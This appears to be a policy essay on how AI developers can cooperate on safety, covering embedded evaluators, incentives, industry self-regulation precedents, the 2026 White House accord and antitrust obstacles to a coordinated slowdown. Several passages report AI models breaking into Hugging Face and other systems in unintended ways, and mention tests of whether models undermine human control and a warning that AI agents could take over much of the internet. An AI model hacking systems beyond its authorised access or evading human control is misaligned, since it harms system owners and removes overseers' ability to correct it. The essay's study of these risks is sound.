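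Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion each over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Because Anthropic is paying for its own scrutiny, an evaluator that wants to keep it as a client has a reason to be gentle. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic admits pooled or government funding would be better. In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

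OpenAI moved more slowly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that it first published principles for outside assessors, one of which would give a company time to fix problems before the findings came out. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
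|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
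| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, without payment |

Critics replied that this was not what Altman had promised. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees about the access, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This is a serious gap, because the models that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased one.

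The assessors also have limited access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the breach before OpenAI fired him, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

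OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

The terms contain some useful protections. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It also expects a broader assessment in early 2027. Starting narrowly is consistent with the gradual openness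 that Askell and colleagues recommended, provided the next step is wider. But if a company promises employee-like access and then delivers less, its rivals have a reason to discount its next promise.

### Secrets, and news of a close race

The main objection to these measures is that openness can reveal a company's secrets to its rivals, since the most informative evidence about danger can also be the most useful to a competitor. Openness can also show rivals how close the race is. A rival that learns it is only slightly behind may cut its testing to get ahead, as in the models of Armstrong and colleagues.

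METR met this problem in its first large study from inside Anthropic. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research, a question that is important for safety and close to the centre of Anthropic's business. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence missing.

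Amodei had promised publication without editorial control, and whether Anthropic kept that promise depends on what counts as editing. Anthropic did not dictate the conclusions, but readers can't check them against most of the best evidence. This matters because METR reports that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations.

Developers can, however, share secrets with evaluators without making them public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should see information that would help malicious users or competitors if released, and publish their reasoned conclusions instead. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators working inside a company can see sensitive material under stronger security controls. This approach follows the 2020 argument for auditors and deals fairly well with the risk of leaking technical methods.

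It does less to contain news of a close race, because a conclusion can reveal that the race is close even when the evidence is withheld. NPR reports that METR's study made people in the field worry about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. Anthropic's rivals can read the study too. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing only how careful a company is being, not how fast it is moving. But when the danger comes partly from speed, the public has a strong claim to know both.

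Rivals also have to trust the evaluator, since they can't see what it saw. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes including embedded evaluators in legislation, which could reduce the risk that one company admits evaluators while its competitors don't. It would also help if the same evaluators worked at several companies. METR is already inside Anthropic and plans two assessments at OpenAI, so each company can judge from experience how thorough METR is before deciding how much to believe its reports on the other. METR would then hold confidential information from both companies. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

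## Rewards, penalties and industry self-regulation

The fourth proposal in the 2019 paper is to reward companies that meet high safety standards and penalise those that don't. Evaluators inside a company may find that it has cut its testing, but that won't deter companies from doing so unless someone is able and willing to act on the findings. Askell and colleagues think good incentives could help with all five factors, but they leave open who would provide the rewards and impose the penalties.

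### Four kinds of incentive

Social incentives, meaning praise and blame, cost almost nothing, but they work poorly if the public can't tell a careful company from a careless one. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, which is a worry about the whole industry.

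In the stag hunt used earlier, blame that falls only on careless companies and lowers their payoff by 2 reduces the trust threshold from two-thirds to one-third, just as a fine would. If both companies are blamed whenever either is careless, the threshold drops only to one-half, because a careful company is then blamed for its rival's carelessness.

Economic incentives can come from governments, philanthropists, customers or the industry itself. For example, a government might buy AI systems only from developers that pass an outside test. Careful companies would then earn more whatever their rivals did, which would raise a and b, the payoffs for developing responsibly. A legal ban on some kinds of development, backed by fines or harsher penalties, would lower c and d, the payoffs for developing irresponsibly.

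The paper's example of an incentive specific to AI is early access to the latest computing power. Being careful slows a company down, and early access would help it make up the lost time. A company that spent two more months on testing might lose little ground to a careless rival if it got new chips two months early in return. But a chipmaker would have to judge which companies were careful and delay sales to the others.

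Askell and colleagues add that a company might want to commit itself to good behaviour by creating its own incentive. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a company that cuts corners against a careful rival gets 5 instead of 3. If a company posts a bond of 3 that it forfeits for carelessness, it does best to be careful whatever its rival does. But a rival without a bond can cut corners and get 5, leaving the first company with nothing. A company that cares only about its own payoff would therefore post a bond only if its rivals did too.

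### Private regulators and shared windfalls

The paper points to two more ambitious schemes. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark set out the first in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show how they would achieve them. AI companies would have to buy services from a licensed regulator of their choice, so the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check how well the regulators did and withdraw licences from those that failed.

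This would suit a government that can't keep up with the technology, since it would have to measure results but not design the methods. But companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose leniency brings a regulator an extra $20 million a year in fees, and losing its licence would cost it $100 million. Leniency is then profitable unless the government has more than a 20% chance of noticing it each year. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them.

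Rare disasters are a harder problem for the scheme, because a regulator's past results are little guide to how likely they are. A regulator whose methods left a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year would still have a 99% chance of a clean record after ten years. For such risks, the government would still have to judge the regulator's methods.

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the other scheme, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any enormous profits. They had in mind profits above about 1% of the world's economic output, which is more than $1 trillion a year. Companies might agree because such profits are unlikely, so the promise costs them little when they make it.

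Sharing the prize can reduce the incentive to rush. Suppose two equally careful companies each have a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 10. One of them could raise its chance to 80% by skipping tests. That increase is worth 3, and the company would expect to lose 2 from accidents, so it skips the tests. If the winner had to give away half the prize, the increase would be worth only 1.5, which is less than the expected loss from accidents, and the company would have no reason to skip them.

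The clause would not affect companies rushing to make ordinary profits, and it might be hard to make a company pay once it had become rich enough to owe the money. OpenAI's history gives some reason for doubt. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything more going to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

### Solder and USB connectors

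OpenAI's blog post gives two examples of industries in which companies comply with a standard without much difficulty. The first is lead-free solder. Since 2006, the European Union has restricted lead in most electronics, so manufacturers had to change their solder to sell there. Manufacturers that complied had little to fear from competitors that didn't, because those competitors couldn't lawfully sell their products in Europe. The post uses this to illustrate Low Exposure. It also helped that laboratories can detect lead in a finished product.

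USB connectors illustrate Low Advantage, because a company has little to gain by departing from the standard. If it changed the shape of its plug, the plug would fit almost nothing. Every customer tests the plug by using it, so no inspector is necessary.

The need for compatibility did not make all USB cables safe. In 2015 and 2016 Benson Leung, an engineer at Google, tested USB-C cables sold online and found many that fitted but broke the standard's electrical rules. One of them ruined his laptop. Manufacturers had to get the shape of the plug right for the cables to fit, but buyers couldn't see whether the wiring met the standard. A company with enough loyal customers can also ignore a common standard. Apple kept its own connector on the iPhone until 2023, when a European law requiring USB-C was about to take effect.

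AI safety is more like the wiring, because buyers can't easily see it either. The solder case is a better precedent, but it depended on a law and a simple test for lead, and there is no equivalent test for whether a model is dangerous.

### Nuclear plants and chemical plants

The nuclear industry is the most hopeful precedent. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Their motive was largely Shared Downside, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

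About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies' plants, and grades what the team finds. It keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run company is embarrassed in front of the others. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. Rees describes how much this mattered at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's repeated criticism and pressure from other companies had little effect until the commission shut the plant down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism of the management to the board of the company that ran the plant, and the top executives soon left.

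Nuclear safety did improve. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to one or two by the early 1990s. But the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement can't all be attributed to INPO.

INPO's members also had an advantage that AI companies lack. In INPO's early years, most were local monopolies whose prices state regulators set, so they lost few customers by helping each other. That changed when about half of America's reactors passed to companies selling power in competitive markets. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared reactors before and after these sales with reactors that hadn't changed hands, and found that safety had if anything improved. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% rise in the reactors'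 operating performance, mainly because they spent less time shut down.

Competition didn't undermine safety at nuclear plants when both the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and a strong regulator oversaw them. This is evidence for the 2019 argument, but it doesn't separate INPO's effect from the regulator's. Nuclear operators also weren't racing to build something first, and a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so avoiding faults was often profitable in itself.

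The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to take part, which meant promising to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. At first, no outsider checked whether they did, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

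In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the programme with other chemical companies, allowing for size and type of business. They used the toxic emissions that American factories had to report between 1987 and 1996. The members had polluted more before the programme started. Afterwards they improved no faster than the others, and possibly more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will join to improve their reputation without doing the work.

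Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They tried to correct for differences between the companies that chose to join Responsible Care and those that did not. Plants owned by members emitted 15.9% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. Plants in the study cut their pollution by about 4% a year on average over the same period, so membership seems to have set a plant back by around four years.

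However, the same two economists found in a companion study that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about 69%, or roughly three a year for every 100 plants. Both studies examined the same programme, which had no sanctions. The results probably differ because an explosion destroys the company's own property and makes the news, while slightly higher emissions mostly harm other people and attract little notice. A voluntary code can help companies avoid failures that would harm the companies themselves.

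Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO may have done better than Responsible Care because it has an agreement with a regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) offer some support for this from other industries. Of the four trade association programmes they compared, the one that threatened to expel bad members did not attract the worst polluters. The American chemical association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s.

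### What a penalty has to be worth

In each of these cases, companies complied when someone could detect a breach and penalize it. European authorities did this for solder, and customers did it for USB plugs. If a company that cheats has a chance q of being caught and the penalty is F, the expected penalty is qF. For self-regulation to work, qF has to be larger than what the company gains by cheating, which is c − a if its rival is careful.

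In the prisoner's dilemma above, that gain is 5 − 3 = 2. If the chance of being caught is 50%, a penalty just above 4 is enough, but at 10% it has to be above 20. Better inspection can therefore make up for weak penalties to some extent, but even certain detection won't deter cheating if the penalty is zero.

The penalty for cheating, F, doesn't have to be a fine. For a nuclear executive, it includes a humiliating meeting and higher insurance premiums. F can also be smaller if the game is a stag hunt, because a company that trusts its rivals to cooperate then has no wish to cheat.

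AI developers have recently done more about q, by admitting embedded evaluators, than about F. They also differ from nuclear companies in how much they stand to gain. If a few months' lead can bring a developer most of the customers for a new kind of product, c − a is large and may outweigh the embarrassment.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The first big test of voluntary promises in AI began in July 2023, when the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, help people recognise AI-generated content and protect the weights (parameters) of unreleased models, since anyone who steals a model's weights can run it. The commitments did not provide for an inspector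 or for penalties.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues broke each commitment down into specific actions and scored all 16 companies on public evidence of those actions. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

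These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences against theft, so the zeros don't prove that they had none. The high scores are also ambiguous, because a company may have planned the work before it promised anything. The study shows more clearly that broken promises would be hard to detect, because companies usually published nothing that a reader could use to check whether they were keeping their promise about weights.

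The scores suggest that companies keep their promises unevenly when the only consequence of breaking them is a low mark from academics two years later.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. They agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also agreed to try to ensure that their systems don't hack into others in unintended ways, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's had done that summer. The accord also provides for internal controls and oversight by each company's board.

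Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times, but it is voluntary and originally had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
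| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance |

The dates make some failures easy to see, such as a company not having hired an auditor by 1 January. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. No published deadline requires the auditors to finish their work or a company to pass an audit. The minimum standards are internal, so one company's could be well below another's. The last commitment is weaker still, because in the White House's statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet.

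Even so, the accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because each company will have an auditor with a reason to look at things the company doesn't publish. If the auditors are competent and can report what they find, q should rise.

### A standards body without a regulator

Three of the signatories are also planning their own organisation. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body that would examine the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they hope to launch it by early 2027 and may call it the Standards Authority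 for Frontier AI.

The paper's model for industry self-regulation is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. It writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine them or bar them from the business. But its power depends partly on the state, because American law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

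Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted federal oversight. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the proposal failed after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. They are now going ahead with a safety organization without the support of a regulator.

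The planned authority could still be useful. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. Certification could partly solve the problem of weak auditors under the White House accord, and a common definition of an incident would make it harder for a company to avoid reporting one. If several certified auditors compete for clients, the arrangement will resemble Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, except that no government will license the private regulators or check their results.

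Membership is another weak point. 李 reports that the working group doesn't expect Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, to take part in the first round of assessments. The companies haven't settled who may or must join. If a major rival stays outside, members bear the cost of the rules while the rival competes without them, which Low Exposure is supposed to prevent. Some people in the industry fear instead that the authority will write standards that keep smaller competitors out. Both could happen, since a rule can be too weak for the leading companies and still too expensive for a newcomer.

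### Who could punish a company

As Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, nobody can penalise a company under the accord itself for missing a deadline. The administration can apply pressure in other ways. When the task force began work in October, it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The government could also buy from other companies or support binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it was already considering whether to give the accord legal force.

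A threat like this may work for a while, but it depends on the wishes of whoever is in office. Neither a company nor its rivals can be sure that the government would punish it, so the rivals have less reason to trust the company than they would if the penalty were automatic. The companies' political ties add to the doubt. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who attended the signing, had given $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump.

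The Federal Trade Commission and the state of California have firmer powers, though neither gets them from the accord. The commission, whose chairman helps lead the task force, can sue companies for deceiving customers. It might sue a company that advertised safety controls it didn't have, but it would have a much weaker case against one that openly let a deadline pass. California could fine a company for breaking its new controls if the company had written them into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. Both powers apply mainly to specific public promises, so companies face less legal risk if their promises are vague.

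Private parties could do more than they have so far. Large customers could refuse to buy from a developer that has no certified auditor, and insurers could charge it more, as the nuclear industry's insurer does with plants that get poor grades. The planned authority could also expel a developer, but the developer could keep selling its models, whereas a brokerage firm expelled from FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public.

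## Agreeing to slow down: antitrust law and rivals outside the agreement

Penalties can stop a company from breaking a safety agreement, but some of these agreements may themselves be illegal. American law forbids many agreements between competitors and lets customers sue for three times what they lost. An agreement also binds only the companies that join it. Both problems are fairly mild when companies agree on safety precautions, but much worse when they agree on how fast to develop AI.

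### A safety floor and a limit on pace

Askell and colleagues propose a safety floor, under which every company keeps up an acceptable level of safety work and competes on everything else. For example, developers might promise to run the same tests before each release and fix any serious fault. A company that learns to do this in three weeks instead of six can release its model sooner, so it still has a reason to work quickly.

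A pace limit restricts speed directly. Developers might agree, for example, to increase the computing power they use for training by no more than 50% each year. A company that found a faster way to test its models couldn't use the time it saved to get further ahead.

In practice, a minimum safety standard and an agreement to slow down overlap, since a standard that required a year of testing would slow everyone down. Amodei's plan of September 2026 contains both. Amodei defines pacing as making sure that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, which is a demanding standard. He also calls for limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In Gan's model, more safety work without slower progress leaves most of the danger in place, which is a reason to want both.

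A pace limit is also harder to defend. According to the 2019 paper, an agreement to end a price war hurts customers, while an agreement to end a race to the bottom could help everyone. A pace limit resembles both. It may make AI safer, but it also gives customers worse models than they would otherwise get and saves the companies money. If two developers each spend $10 billion a year trying to outdo each other and end up level, an agreement to spend $5 billion each saves them $5 billion apiece, whether or not the race was dangerous. So companies may want to slow down together even if they aren't worried about safety.

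### How American courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of their effect. These normally include agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers.

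For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. Courts would probably apply this rule to a shared safety test. A pace limit looks more like a limit on output, although a court might still weigh its effects because the arrangement is unusual.

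Competition authorities have previously acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Unlike pollution controls, the technology AI companies would hold back might endanger the public, but the companies would still be competitors agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

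Developers who agreed to slow down would also have trouble defending the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The court replied that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and that anyone who wants an exception for a particular industry should ask Congress.

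The engineers' argument was very close to the one in "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development". A company that told a court that competition makes AI less safe would therefore be making an argument that the Supreme Court has already refused to consider. It would do better to argue that a safety agreement improves competition. For example, a shared safety test could let buyers tell safe models from risky ones, which would give developers a reason to compete on safety. It's much harder to think of a similar argument for an agreement to limit the pace of development.

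### Designing a pause that might be legal

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined many proposed forms of cooperation among AI developers, mainly under European law. The European Union also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts some that promote technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and enough competition remains. Hua and Belfield saw a real tension between competition law and cooperation on safety, but they thought careful design could ease much of it.

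Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023) proposed a more specific scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and tells the other developers, which pause related work. The developers then study the danger and resume only when they have adequate precautions. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions and name antitrust law as one of the main obstacles. The last column below shows how the American rules apply to each version.

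| Version | Why the other developers pause | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, if each company really decides alone |
| Agreement | They promised in advance to pause if any model failed | High, because competitors have agreed to stop work |
| Shared auditor | They promised to pause if an auditor they all use finds a failure | Somewhat lower, because the auditor can keep their secrets apart |
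| Law | The government requires it | Low, because the companies are obeying a rule |

The voluntary version is the safest one that companies can adopt without a new law, but it gives them the least assurance, because a company that pauses can only hope that its rivals will feel enough pressure to follow.

A coordinated pause is still easier to defend than a general limit on pace. It starts with evidence of a problem in a particular model and ends when the developers have dealt with it, so they could plausibly argue that they restricted competition no more than necessary.

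### September 2026

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, about six weeks after the employees' statement that gave it its name. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks that mattered. Current models show in detail how AI can go wrong. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. Within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet if safeguards don't improve.

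The plan has three steps. First, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would help where the law hindered an agreement. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other leading companies responded within hours. At about 11 a.m. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right." Musk had signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

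Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. The essay asked the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

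On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege a single violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act and ask for triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

The plaintiffs rely on the companies' own announcements. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer that the other chief executives accepted. They also argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's decision not to wait for one shows intent.

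A company can face antitrust action for making a public offer to a rival. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive offered its only rival an end to a price war on a call with investors. But section 1 requires an actual agreement, and the September endorsements don't mention a speed, a date or any way for companies to check on each other. Companies can all say that slower progress would be wise without promising one another anything.

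The companies need clear, verifiable promises to trust each other, but such promises are also the best evidence a plaintiff could have. Vague statements are safer in court because they do little to change what anyone expects.

The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), they claim that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less, ten million subscribers would lose $240 million in a year, and triple damages would be $720 million. But the plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement hasn't affected any product yet, and a court would have to estimate the value of improvements that never happened.

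The plaintiffs don't deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could kill everyone if the companies controlled its safety through private agreements. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. This leaves the collective action problem unsolved, because a company has little reason to slow down alone if it would lose its customers to faster rivals.

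In early October the companies had not answered the complaint, and their answers were due on 14 and 15 October. The court had not certified a class, the step that would let the four plaintiffs sue on behalf of other subscribers. It has scheduled a first case conference for 23 December.

### Whether the companies need an exemption

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. In the earlier stag hunt, mutual cooperation is worth 8 to each company and the trust threshold is two-thirds. If each company expects legal costs of 1 when both cooperate, the payoff falls to 7 and the threshold rises to 80%. If each expects costs of 2, the payoff falls to 6, the same as for cutting corners against a careful rival, so a company would gain nothing by cooperating even if it were certain that its rival would too. An antitrust exemption would remove these costs.

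Most antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted in November opposed a special exception to antitrust law. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked whether existing law could already handle agreements to slow down or coordinate new AI capabilities. Most of the unnamed contributors thought it could, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. One conceded that fear of lawsuits might discourage some useful cooperation but did not think this justified an exception. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that its developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

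Several contributors doubted that Congress would write a good antitrust exemption. New technology could soon make an exemption obsolete, and officials can revise or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. One contributor warned that industries have often set safety standards that really served to limit competition.

In a well-known example from 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects cables in buildings, learned that an influential safety code might approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. Some people were honestly worried about toxic fumes from burning plastic, which made the manoeuvre harder to condemn. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law.

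In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller also argues that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. But such a letter doesn't stop customers from suing, so it wouldn't have prevented the September case.

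A law first passed in 1984 gives joint research more protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the government. The law suits shared work on safety problems, but it doesn't generally cover an agreement that restricts what the partners research on their own, as a pace limit would.

The case for an antitrust exemption is therefore weak for agreements on minimum safety standards and stronger for agreements to limit the pace of development. But if Congress has to pass a law before companies can agree to slow down, it could set the limit itself, which could also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

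### From a pact to a law

Amodei moved in this direction in November. In the follow-up essay, he outlines federal legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which then does the same. Anthropic has also taken first steps towards following these principles.

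Companies run much less legal risk if they lobby together for a law than if they agree among themselves how fast to develop AI. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying from antitrust suits, even when the competitors would profit from the law.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they comply with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points. He would let federal law replace state law on ordinary matters such as labelling AI content, but not on the most advanced models.

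Releases did not slow down that autumn. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new leading models in November, and the research group Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's model scored above the earlier trend on Epoch's capabilities index.

This doesn't show that the September pledges were empty, because the companies had probably done much of the work on these models before making the pledges. Progress inside a company can also slow without affecting its next release. A fairer test will be how the companies treat models they began after September, and outsiders will need the embedded evaluators to find out. For now there is no public sign that the four endorsements changed the pace of development.

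### Rivals in China

A federal law would bind both Meta and Anthropic, but not a company in Beijing. Askell and colleagues leave competition between states largely to later research, while Amodei treats it as a limit on the plan. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down more, he warns, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

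This claim is about Low Exposure. If the companies that slow down are one player and their Chinese rivals are the other, the payoff b is what the companies get when they are careful and their rivals aren't. That payoff is tolerable while the companies still lead, but it may fall sharply once they lose the lead.

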